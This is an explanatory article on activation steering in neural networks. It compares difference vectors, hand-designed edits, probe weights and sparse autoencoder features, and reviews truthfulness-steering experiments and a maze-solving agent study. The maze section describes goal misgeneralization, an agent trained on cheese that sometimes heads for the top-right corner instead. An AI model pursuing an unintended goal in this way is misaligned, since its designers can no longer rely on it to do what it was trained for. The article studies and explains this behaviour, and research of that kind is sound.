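# Steering vectors from paired inputs compared with hand-designed activation edits and learned probes

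## Three ways to choose a change to a network's activations

Activation steering changes a trained neural network's behavior by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. It leaves the network's weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning trains them further. Prompting changes only the input. Researchers also call activation steering activation engineering or representation engineering. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, prefer the last name because it also covers methods that edit weights.

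Researchers can choose which activations to change, and by how much, in three ways. The first is to run the network on contrasting inputs and subtract one set of activations from the other, which requires pairs of inputs. The second is to work out what particular units encode and write the change by hand, which requires knowledge of the units. The third is to train a small classifier to detect a property in the activations and use its weights as the direction of change, which requires labelled examples. The methods may differ in how well they produce the intended effect and how much they disrupt the network's other behavior.

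### Layers, activations and the forward pass

A neural network is a stack of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the resulting list on. The input enters as numbers, such as pixel values or codes for pieces of text. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, such as a class of image, a move open to an agent or the next piece of text. Running the network once from input to output is called a forward pass. The lists of numbers in between are called activations, and each number in a list belongs to one unit, or neuron.

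Many vision networks and game-playing agents arrange their activations in channels, which are two-dimensional grids whose cells correspond roughly to places in the picture. A language model instead holds one list of activations for each token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The list at one token's position, which every layer updates, is called the residual stream. Information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so an edit at the fifth token can affect the sixth but not the first four. Each forward pass yields one new token, which the software appends to the text before running the model again.

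To edit an activation, the software runs the network as far as a chosen layer, overwrites the activation there, and lets the remaining layers compute from the new values. The *pyvene* library (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) does this with hooks, which are small functions that run whenever the network calls a given component. One kind of hook saves the activation and another sets it. The edit doesn't affect earlier layers, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that it can affect all later ones. This is one reason an edit aimed at a single behaviour may disturb others.

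An activation edit lasts for one forward pass. Generating text takes many passes, so the researcher must also choose whether to apply the edit at every token, only to the prompt, or at a single position. Adding the same vector at every position on every pass has the same effect as changing a constant inside the network, which explains why *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes steering vectors as adding "a learned bias".

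### Subtracting activations on contrasting inputs

Suppose a researcher wants a language model to write more formally. They collect a hundred pairs of letters, each pair about the same matter, one letter formal and the other chatty. They run the model on all of them and record the activation h at one layer and one token position, often the last. The difference vector is

v = mean of [h(positive input) − h(negative input)],

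where the formal letters are the positive inputs. Whatever the two letters in a pair have in common, such as the language and the subject, contributes to both activations and largely cancels. Whatever differs stays in, including differences that the researcher never intended. If the formal letters are always longer, v carries length along with formality. Wehner and colleagues give a less obvious case: when the inputs are multiple-choice questions followed by an answer letter, the researcher has to shuffle the letters, or the vector may pick up "A" versus "B".

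This is why researchers prefer matched contrast pairs, which differ in the property of interest and, ideally, in nothing else. Matching helps because it controls which letters enter the two sets. With equally many positive and negative inputs, the mean of the differences equals the difference of the two means, so re-pairing the same two hundred letters at random would give exactly the same v.

To use the vector, the researcher adds a multiple of it to the activation on a new input:

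h′ = h + αv.

The number α is the steering strength. At α = 1, the activation moves by the average difference between the activations for formal and chatty letters. A negative α moves it towards chattiness. A very large α can move the activation far from any that the later layers processed in training. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, counters this by rescaling the edited activation to its original length, so that only its direction changes.

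The method assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and that activations further along that direction represent more of the concept. If the network stores a concept along a curve instead, a straight step may move the activations off the curve.

### Writing the edit by hand

In a hand-designed edit, the researcher uses knowledge of the units to choose which ones to change, at which positions, and to what values. This requires no contrasting input. Wu and colleagues give a minimal example for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in which the edit sets units 10, 11 and 12 to zero at the third token, in the output of the first layer's component that processes each token separately. In an image network, a position is a cell in a grid, so the edit can target a place in the picture as well as a property.

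A hand-designed edit relies on knowledge from earlier study of the network. A researcher may display one channel's activations for many inputs and notice that the strongest ones follow a certain object. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of study, followed by tests of both hand-designed edits and difference vectors on the same agent.

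In many networks, though, no single neuron represents a given concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) describes this problem, called polysemanticity, in which one neuron mixes several unrelated concepts and one concept may spread over many neurons. A researcher who sets such a neuron by hand changes several concepts at once and none of them completely.

### Using a probe's weights as a direction

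A probe is a classifier that predicts a property from activations. To build one for formality, the researcher runs the model on letters labelled formal or chatty, records h for each, and fits the classifier to the labels. A linear probe computes a score

s = w · h + b,

that is, it multiplies each activation by its own weight, sums the products and adds a constant. A positive score means "formal". Training adjusts w and b and leaves the network untouched.

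Since w has one entry for each unit, it has the same shape as h, and a researcher can add a multiple of it to h: h′ = h + αw. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) uses this formula for both difference vectors and probe weights. The probe's score becomes w · h + b + α|w|², so any positive α raises it, and no other step of the same length raises it more. Vision researchers call both kinds of vector concept activation vectors, a term for any direction that represents a concept.

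The guarantee covers only the probe's score. Wu and colleagues warn that a classifier can pick up information that is present in an activation but plays no part in what the network does next. In that case, pushing the activation along w changes the score but possibly nothing else. Wehner and colleagues report the further criticism that a probe gives a direction but not how far to move. Doubling both w and b doubles the length of w but leaves the boundary between "formal" and "chatty" unchanged. The length of a difference vector, by contrast, is the average gap between the two sets.

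### Sparse autoencoder features

Polysemanticity prompted researchers to look for better units than the neurons a network happens to have. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns such units from a large collection of activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe a standard form. An encoder turns h into a much longer list of feature activations,

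fᵢ(h) = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ),

and a decoder tries to rebuild h from them,

ĥ = b₀ + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + …,

where dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i. Training minimises the squared error |h − ĥ|² plus a penalty on the sum of fᵢ(h)|dᵢ|. The error term rewards a faithful copy; the penalty drives most features to zero on any given input. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active at a token.

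The training uses no labels, so someone must work out afterwards what each feature represents, usually by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Xie instead compares two sets of inputs, such as prompts with and without an instruction, by counting how often each feature ranks among the most active at the last token. Xie then keeps the features that rank high only when the instruction is present. Either method can fail. Wehner and colleagues caution that an engineer who wants a feature for honesty may find none in the dictionary, and a feature that responds to a concept in the input need not cause that concept to appear in the output.

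Editing a selected feature therefore combines a learned direction with hand design. An algorithm learns the direction from data, as it would for a probe, but without being given the concept. The researcher then picks the feature because of what it seems to encode and assigns it a value, as in a hand-designed edit. These choices leave room for judgement and error, since two people searching the same dictionary for "formality" may choose different features.

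There is also more than one way to edit the chosen feature. Clamping holds it at a fixed value c during the forward pass; Templeton and colleagues state c as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation. If the next layer then receives the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation, the edit also introduces reconstruction error. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) avoids this error by adding dᵢ to h as an ordinary steering vector. One can also clamp the feature and keep the part of h that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The edit is then h′ = h + (c − fᵢ(h))dᵢ, so the size of the addition depends on how active the feature already was.

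### Four things to do with an activation

A researcher can add a direction to an activation or project it out, whether the direction is a probe's weights or a difference vector. The table shows four operations on a two-unit activation, h = (4, 3), with the direction v = (1, 1).

| Operation | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | h + αv, with α = 2 | (6, 5) |
| Clamping | hold the first unit at 0 | (0, 3) |
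| Projecting out | h − [(h · v)/(v · v)]v | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Copying from another run | use that run's activation, here (1, 6) | (1, 6) |

Adding moves every activation by the same step, so a letter that was already formal gets the same push as a chatty one. Clamping fixes the final value, so the size of the step varies. Projecting out removes the part of the activation that lies along v and can never increase it. Clamping to zero and projecting out both treat zero as neutral, which it may not be, since a unit's activation can stay around 5 on ordinary inputs. For that reason, Heimersheim and Nanda consider a unit's average over a dataset a slightly more principled replacement.

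Copying, usually called activation patching, needs two inputs but no direction. In the example that Lincroft and colleagues use, one pass processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations, and a second processes "The Colosseum is in" for comparison. A third pass repeats the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried enough of the difference between the prompts to shift it. The result depends on which inputs are paired. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that copying from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt would locate where the model represents the language of the text, not the landmark. Copying is also a special case of adding, because subtracting the Colosseum activation from the Eiffel Tower activation and adding the difference back to the Colosseum run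 at α = 1 gives exactly the Eiffel Tower activation. Averaging the differences over many pairs loses this exact match in the hope of finding a vector that works on other inputs.

### Precision, side effects and transfer

Precision is how closely an edit produces the intended change, in the intended amount and place. Suppose a family asks a heating engineer to cool one bedroom by two degrees. Cooling it by five degrees, or cooling the landing instead, would be imprecise. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures part of precision as "target efficacy", for which another language model grades each answer 0 if the chosen concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clear. This score can show whether an edit produced the intended kind of change, but checking whether the change was the right size requires a target stated as an amount.

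A side effect is any unintended change in behaviour caused by the edit. A fault seen after steering may have been there before, so Yang and colleagues subtract the steered model's score from the unsteered model's on the same prompts. The side effects found also depend on which behaviours are tested. Goyal and Daumé, who call the absence of side effects "specificity", separate general abilities such as fluency from behaviour closely related to the target. For a model that refuses too many harmless questions, the related behaviour is its refusal of harmful ones, which an edit could badly damage without affecting the model's arithmetic.

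Transfer is whether an edit made from one set of inputs works on other inputs, tasks or models. Yang and colleagues measure transfer between languages by dividing the improvement on prompts in four other languages by the improvement in English. Side effects need the same check, because an edit that causes none on the original inputs may still cause them on others. Goyal and Daumé test for this separately and call it robustness.

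An edit's intended effect and its side effects both depend on the steering strength, α. At α = 0 the edit does nothing, so it causes no damage. Low damage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the intended change. If two methods are each tested at a single strength, a difference between them may only show that one was applied more strongly.

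## Why the three methods give different directions from the same data

The three methods can give different directions for formality from the same hundred pairs of formal and chatty letters, even when each is applied correctly. A difference vector contains whatever differs on average between the activations for the formal letters and those for the chatty ones. A probe's weights also depend on how much the activations vary among letters of the same kind. A hand-designed edit contains only what its designer chose to include. Which direction is best depends on whether the researcher wants to detect formality, add it to an activation or remove it.

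### What matching changes

Re-pairing the letters leaves the difference vector at μ₁ − μ₀, the mean activation of the formal letters minus that of the chatty ones, so pairing can help only by making everything else equal in the two sets. Suppose formality adds a vector c to the activation and being long adds a vector q. If a fraction p₁ of the formal letters and p₀ of the chatty ones are long, the difference vector is

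v = μ₁ − μ₀ = c + (p₁ − p₀)q.

Matching the sets on length, or balancing length across them in any other way, makes p₁ equal to p₀, so the second term is zero. Strict pairs work better when there are few examples, because the content each pair shares cancels exactly rather than only on average. The formula assumes that the effects of formality and length add. If formality affects activations differently in long letters than in short ones, even perfectly matched pairs give only an average of its effects.

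### Why a probe gives less weight to noisy units

Linear discriminant analysis, a classical way to fit a linear probe, computes

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here Σ is the within-class covariance, which measures how much each unit varies, and how units vary together, among letters of the same class. When the units vary independently, Σ⁻¹ divides each unit's mean difference by that unit's variance. A unit that varies a lot for other reasons therefore gets a small weight, even if formality changes it strongly. This weighting makes w a good classifier, but it also means that w doesn't show how formality changes the activations.

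Logistic regression, the more common kind of probe, gives the same direction under ideal conditions. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) proves this for unlimited data in which both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix, Σ. A language model usually has more units per layer than the researcher has examples, so the Σ estimated from those examples has no inverse. Researchers make it invertible by adding a small constant to its diagonal.

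### An illustration with two units

In this example with invented numbers, a layer has two units. Formality adds (2, 1) to the activation, length adds (0, 3) when the text is long, and each unit has separate random noise with a variance of 0.25. Length is the nuisance, a property that affects the activation but that the researcher doesn't want to change.

If 80% of the formal letters and 20% of the chatty ones are long, the difference vector is (2, 1) + 0.6 × (0, 3) = (2, 2.8). Most of its second entry comes from length. Matched pairs remove the length difference and give (2, 1).

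A probe can be fitted to matched pairs, half of them long. Within each class, the first unit varies only with noise, so its variance is 0.25. The second unit also varies with length, which adds 3² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.25 and brings its variance to 2.5. The probe's direction is (2/0.25, 1/2.5) = (8, 0.4), which gives almost no weight to the second unit. Even on the unmatched letters, the formula gives about (8, 1.7), so the probe's direction excludes much of the length effect that the difference vector includes. A researcher who knows that the first unit responds to formality and not to length might write (2, 0) by hand.

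We can compare the four directions as activation edits by scaling each to add 2 to the first unit. The matched difference vector then equals the formality effect exactly, while the unmatched one equals the formality effect plus 60% of the effect of a long letter. The probe's direction becomes (2, 0.1), which is the formality effect minus 30% of the long-letter effect. The hand-designed edit is the formality effect minus a third of the long-letter effect.

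Removal gives a different ranking. The table shows what happens when the researcher projects out each direction.

| Direction | Nuisance removed | Concept left |
|---|---|---|
| Difference vector, unmatched: (2, 2.8) | 81% | 47% |
| Difference vector, matched: (2, 1) | 45% | 0% |
| Probe on matched pairs: (8, 0.4) | 5% | 40% |
| First unit, chosen by hand: (2, 0) | 0% | 45% |

The percentages are lengths relative to the original vector, (0, 3) or (2, 1). The removed part and the remainder are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the original. A nuisance vector that loses a part 81% as long as itself therefore still keeps 58% of its length.

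Of the four directions, the matched difference vector is the best for adding formality to the activations. Projecting it out removes formality completely, but also removes much of the length information, which the network may need to end the letter at the right point. Projecting out the probe's direction preserves nearly all of the length information but leaves 40% of the formality. The best direction for adding a concept therefore need not be the least harmful one to remove. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) measures this trade-off in image classifiers.

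### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem before researchers began steering language models. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn that a surgeon who used a classifier's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong brain tissue. In their simplest example, one sensor records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so it gives both sensors weights of equal size even though the second contains none of the signal.

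A classifier can even give more weight to the sensor without the signal. In another of their examples, the two classes have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so they differ only in the first sensor. The noise in the two sensors is correlated, and the best weights are proportional to (1, 2). With these weights, the classifier's score has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first sensor alone and 0.04 for the second.

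Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, and distinguish it from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. For a single filter w, the pattern is proportional to Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance of all the data. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show that the pattern of a linear discriminant always points along the difference between the class means. In the two-unit illustration, converting the filter (8, 0.4) to its pattern gives back (2, 1). The conversion does not correct for a badly balanced dataset, so with the unmatched letters it would return (2, 2.8), which still includes the effect of length.

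Sparse autoencoders have both a filter and a pattern for every feature. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) treats the encoder as the filter, which detects a feature, and the decoder as the pattern, which represents it. That is a reason to steer with the decoder's direction, as the formulas for editing features do.

### Removing a concept while sparing its neighbours

Projecting out a direction is a blunt operation because the same direction determines both how much of the concept the edit finds in an activation and what the edit subtracts. If the directions for the concept and a neighbouring concept have cosine ρ, projecting out the first leaves the second with 1 − ρ² times its original squared length, as *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) sets out.

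Separating the two purposes avoids this loss. In the illustration, the first unit responds only to formality, so half its activation measures how much formality is present. Subtracting that multiple of (2, 1),

h′ = h − (h₁/2)(2, 1),

removes formality completely and leaves (0, 3) untouched. The edit finds the concept with the hand-chosen unit and subtracts the matched difference vector. It has a price. An edit of this kind can lengthen other activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), here 1.12, and *Hidden not Deleted* notes that this amplification grows as the two directions become nearly parallel.

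Researchers seldom know of a unit as clean as that one, but they can estimate a substitute from data. *LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest average change, in squared distance, that leaves no linear classifier able to detect the concept. Earlier methods had assumed that the answer must be an orthogonal projection, and in general it isn't. For a concept with two classes, the edit measures the concept along the probe's direction and subtracts along the difference vector:

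h′ = h − [w · (h − μ)/(w · v)]v,

where μ is the mean of all the activations. On the matched letters this removes all of the formality and about 5% of the long-letter effect, a better result than projecting out either direction by itself.

If the class of every input is known when the edit is made, there is no need to estimate it from the activation. A post by EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, shows that when the classes are equally large, the smallest sufficient edit adds half of v to each negative activation and subtracts half of v from each positive one. This leaves differences within each class unchanged. The post also warns that such an edit can make the concept easier for a non-linear classifier to detect, because the edit depends on the label.

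### When nobody knows how the network reads the concept

The differences above don't determine which direction will most change the network's behavior. Suppose the network's later layers measure formality with a score β · h + constant. Adding a vector of a given length to h then changes the score most if the vector points along β. If the probe's weights happen to equal β, the probe's direction is the best one to add. But β is unknown, and the network's score may also differ from the researcher's labels.

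Nora Belrose argued in a 2023 post on the EleutherAI blog that the difference vector is the safest choice in this position. The argument assumes that the network's score is linear and that it predicts the researcher's labels better than giving the same answer for every input. "Better" means a lower loss, for any loss that is convex and never increases when a prediction moves towards the right answer, which includes the usual classification losses.

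So β · v must be positive. If it were zero or negative, the formal letters' average score would be no higher than the chatty ones'. Replacing each score with its class average cannot raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Replacing both class averages with the overall average cannot raise it either, because that moves each class's score towards the right answer or leaves it unchanged. The resulting constant prediction would be at least as good as the network's score, which contradicts the assumption.

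Adding v therefore always raises the network's score. A step in any direction not parallel to v can lower the score, because a permissible β can put a large weight against the part of the step at right angles to v. For the matched letters, suppose a network's score is −h₁ + 5h₂. Adding (2, 1) raises it by 3, while adding the probe's (8, 0.4) lowers it by 6 and adding the hand-designed (2, 0) lowers it by 2.

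That network is contrived, and the theorem is about the worst case. It guarantees the sign of the change but not its size, since β · v may be positive but tiny, and it doesn't cover side effects. On unmatched letters, the guaranteed direction is (2, 2.8), which includes the length difference because the assumptions allow for a network that tracks length. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer the difference vector to a probe's weights for a given dataset, but the dataset still has to be chosen carefully.

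### Early tests on truthfulness

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) compared the two directions in *Inference-Time Intervention*, before this theory was in place. They tried to make LLaMA-7B, an early open language model from Meta, answer more truthfully. They paired the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, with true and false answers to make 5,918 labelled examples. They fitted a separate probe to each attention head, a component that carries information between tokens, and the best probe was 83.3% accurate. They edited only the heads with the most accurate probes. At every generated token, they added a multiple of either the probe's weights or the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers.

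Li and colleagues' main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model cannot do well by declining to comment. The score was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe's weights and 42.3% with the mean difference. They tuned the steering strength separately for each direction, so the probe's poor result was not simply due to one fixed, unsuitable strength.

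The mean difference also had the larger side effect. On ordinary web text, it shifted the model's next-token predictions by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.27, compared with 0.06 for the probe's weights, where zero means the predictions are unchanged. The mean difference achieved more at its chosen strength, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would achieve more for the same amount of disruption.

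In another test relevant to the warning from neuroimaging, Li and colleagues fitted one probe to all the heads together and edited the individual units with the largest weights, keeping the number of edited units the same. The share of truthful answers rose to 55.3%, but the combined score was only 39.2% and the divergence on web text reached 1.95. One possible explanation is that the units with large weights were ones that help a classifier cancel noise.

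They also tested transfer, but only for the mean difference. The vector made from TruthfulQA raised accuracy on three other question sets: from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU.

Marks and Tegmark tested their directions on data that differed more from the data used to produce them. They made directions from simple statements, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and tested them on statements about the English meanings of Spanish words. They prompted LLaMA-2 models to label each statement true or false, and used the directions to shift the activations at the end of the statement. A score of 0 means that the shift had no effect, and a score of 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones.

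| Statements used to make the direction | 13B, probe | 13B, mean difference | 70B, probe | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

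In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference was far more effective than the probe, although both kinds of direction classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the probe trained on the cities data even outperformed the mean difference at turning true statements into false ones, scoring 0.99 against 0.89.

The logistic probes may have done worse than the mean difference partly because their steps were shorter. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, judged by its own probe, one step turned the average false statement into the average true one. For the mean difference v, that step is v itself. For a logistic probe with direction w, it is the projection of v onto w, which is never longer than v and is much shorter when the two directions are far apart.

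An edit can change whether the model treats a statement as true even when the edit's direction doesn't isolate truth. The direction in the last row of the table came from non-factual text that ended in either a probable or an improbable word, yet it scored 0.70. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because the true Spanish statements were also the more probable ones, with a correlation of 0.95.

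### Comparisons at an equal side effect

Sadeghi and Becker removed the difference in disruption by design. Instead of comparing two directions, they made a continuous family of them,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where I is the identity matrix. Small values of λ give something close to a linear discriminant, and very large ones give the mean difference. They tested the family for truthfulness and for the sentiment of reviews in three models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For each model and concept, they read off every direction's steering effect at the strength that produced the same average divergence on neutral sentences.

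The best direction for detecting a concept was never the best one for steering in these six combinations. The best steering direction was closer to the mean difference, and the same held in 59 of 60 cases when the layer was varied. This is stronger evidence than the 2023 experiments provided, because no direction could steer better just by disturbing the model more. The result covers one family of directions computed by formula, not every probe a researcher might train, and equal disruption on neutral text doesn't guarantee equal disruption on other tasks.

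The mean difference was not always the best steering direction. For sentiment, a direction partway along the family steered 27–56% more strongly, but this advantage varied by layer and shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matched texts for probing and steering.

In one experiment, directions were transferred from one model to another through a linear map fitted to neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance performance at detecting the concept. In 11 of 12 model pairs, the mean-difference direction kept less of its steering effect than the probe kept of its accuracy, but nine of the pairs were inconclusive by criteria set beforehand.

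Averaging can also remove the effect of directions that work well for single inputs. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) sorted activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning by whether copying them into a run without such reasoning produced the right answer. For each question, they made a direction by subtracting half the mean of the unsuccessful activations from the mean of the successful ones. They avoided probe weights because of the distinction between filters and patterns. Turning one activation towards the question's own direction raised the average accuracy of LLaMA 3.1 8B on 25 tasks from 46% to 85%. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%. The method needs the correct answer to sort the activations, so it cannot yet supply a direction for a question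 whose answer is unknown.

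## A maze-solving agent: subtracting a vector or setting one activation by hand

Designing an activation edit by hand requires understanding what some of the network's units do. Mini and colleagues understood some of the units in an agent that moves a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. They tried both difference vectors and hand-designed edits at the same layer, and could check exactly how each edit changed the mouse's path through the maze.

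### The agent and its two destinations

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had earlier trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the cheese, and it trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. At each step the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze and gives a probability for each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which compute each activation from a small neighbourhood in the layer before. It has no memory, so every step is a fresh forward pass.

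The mouse always starts at the bottom left. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to that corner were nearly the same thing. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to that corner. It still navigates competently, but sometimes towards something its designers didn't intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

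The agent chooses between the cheese and the top-right corner at the decision square, where the paths to them separate. The mazes have no loops, so each has at most one such square. In 5,239 runs on mazes that had one, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues could predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The last distance would not matter to an efficient route planner, since the mouse has to walk around the walls. The agent's choice apparently depended partly on how near the cheese was in the picture.

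Mini and colleagues made all their edits about halfway through the network, at a layer with 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 in total. The maze grid has 25×25 squares, so each activation covers a patch about one and a half squares wide and can't pick out an exact square.

### Subtracting the cheese vector

To compute the "cheese vector", the researchers drew one maze twice, with and without the cheese, and left the mouse at its starting square in both pictures. They ran the network on each picture and subtracted the activations at the chosen layer:

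v = h(cheese, start) − h(no cheese, start).

The two pictures differ by only a few pixels, so this contrast pair is about as closely matched as a pair can be. Each maze gets its own vector from a single pair, with no averaging. On every later step in that maze, the software adds αv to the activations, with α = −1.

At the starting square, the edited activation is h(cheese, start) − v. By the definition of v, this equals h(no cheese, start), so the remaining layers compute exactly what they would in a maze without cheese. At another square s, the edited activation is h(cheese, s) − v, which equals h(no cheese, s) only if the cheese changes the activations by the same amount at s as at the start. The earlier layers are non-linear, so a unit might well respond differently to the cheese when the mouse is beside it.

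The convolutional layers limit this problem because they pass information only between neighbouring cells. By this layer, a pixel in the middle of the picture can have influenced only 100 of the 256 activations in a channel, and a pixel in a corner only 25. Subtracting v still removes the cheese exactly unless the mouse's starting or current square is close enough to the cheese to influence the same activations, in which case the outcome is uncertain.

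Over 100 mazes, the subtraction lowered the median probability of heading for the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of heading for the top-right corner rose substantially and the probability of other actions hardly changed, so the edit sent the mouse to its other destination rather than making it wander. The subtraction noticeably raised the probability of heading for the cheese in only one maze, by 0.005. The mazes were the first 100 from the generator, so nobody had picked them for their results. But Turner, a co-author of the study, explained in a 2023 post that the team chose the layer by trying the subtraction at every available one and keeping the one that looked interesting.

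To test whether any disturbance of this size would stop the mouse from pursuing the cheese, the researchers added random numbers of similar magnitude to the entries of the cheese vector. The mouse's movements became incoherent. This control is rather weak, because a random vector alters activations all over the grid, whereas the cheese vector is zero outside the area that the cheese's pixels affect. Better evidence comes from subtracting one maze's cheese vector in another maze where the cheese lay elsewhere. This didn't change the mouse's behaviour, even though the vector was a genuine difference vector of ordinary size.

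The vector transfers between mazes with different walls if the cheese is in the same position. Mini and colleagues estimated by eye that it works only when the cheese is within about two tiles of its original position. The vector's shape would explain this narrow range. It has a separate entry for every channel at every position, so it specifies a place as well as a property. Researchers usually give a language model's steering vector one entry per unit and add the same entries at each token.

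Adding the vector at α = +1 did not make the agent seek the cheese more. Other strengths made no appreciable difference in either direction.

Turner also repeated the procedure on the other agents in Langosco's collection, which had trained with cheese in top-right blocks ranging from 1×1 to 15×15. He computed a new vector for each agent, so this tested the method rather than the transfer of one vector between networks. He had predicted with 80% confidence that the method would work on at least seven of the other 14 agents. It worked on every agent that ever went out of its way for cheese, although the result was ambiguous for the 2×2 agent and less clean for the 14×14 one. With the 6×6 agent, adding the vector did increase cheese-seeking in the maze he tried.

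### Adding the top-right vector

Peli Grietzer, another member of the team, noticed that the agent was more strongly drawn to the top right when the maze had an open path to the extreme corner of the grid. Turner turned this observation into a contrast pair: a maze, and a copy of it with a corridor opened to the corner. The mouse and the cheese stayed where they were. The "top-right vector" is the difference

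v = h(corridor to the corner, start) − h(original maze, start).

The formula in the study's main text reverses the two mazes, but the study's appendix and Turner's post both subtract the original maze.

Adding this vector at α = +1 made the agent more likely to head for the corner from the decision squares of the same 100 mazes. In the first maze, the unedited agent settles in a dead end on the right, well below the corner, while the edited agent goes all the way up. The vector usually had less effect in small mazes, and in one it had none.

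Turner tried several strengths in that first maze. Adding half the vector had a minor effect, and adding the whole vector had a strong one. Adding five times the vector had little further effect, and even at ten times the mouse's behaviour remained roughly sensible. At twenty times, the mouse became much more likely to move down or left wherever it stood. Because of this wide plateau, a user needn't tune α carefully to send the mouse to the corner. The plateau also limits precision, because it makes intermediate amounts of attraction difficult to produce.

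Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the agent avoid the corner, and Turner could not explain why.

The top-right vector often transferred between mazes, but sometimes imperfectly. One made from the first maze took the mouse to the corner of another maze, but in a third it made the mouse tend to go up and then right without reaching the corner. When Turner added a vector made in a 3×3 maze to the network's activations in a much larger maze, the mouse navigated competently to the middle. The generator places small mazes in the centre of the grid and fills the space around them with wall, so the top-right corner of a 3×3 maze is near the middle of the picture. The vector probably encoded that position. If so, the top-right vector may transfer more widely than the cheese vector because large mazes all have their corner in nearly the same place, while the cheese can be anywhere.

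Mini and colleagues also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same forward pass, and obtained both effects. They were surprised that the vectors didn't interfere with each other. The vectors may not have interfered because they mostly alter different parts of the grid when the cheese is far from the corner.

### Finding the channels that follow the cheese

The cheese vector helped the team find channels they could edit by hand. Grietzer looked through the channels it affected and found that channel 55 had positive activations where the cheese was and negative ones elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly but reliably less attracted to the cheese. The researchers then moved the cheese around mazes while watching all 128 channels, and picked out eleven whose positive activations moved with the cheese.

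A channel can track the cheese's location without affecting what the agent does, so Mini and colleagues tested the eleven channels by copying their activations from one maze into a forward pass on another. If the channels influence the agent only by conveying where the cheese is, this should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and otherwise should make the agent act as if the cheese were where it was in the first maze. Over 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they matched.

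Another measure gave weaker support. For 30 mazes, the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square, and repeated the test with eleven channels chosen at random from the rest.

| Channels copied | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

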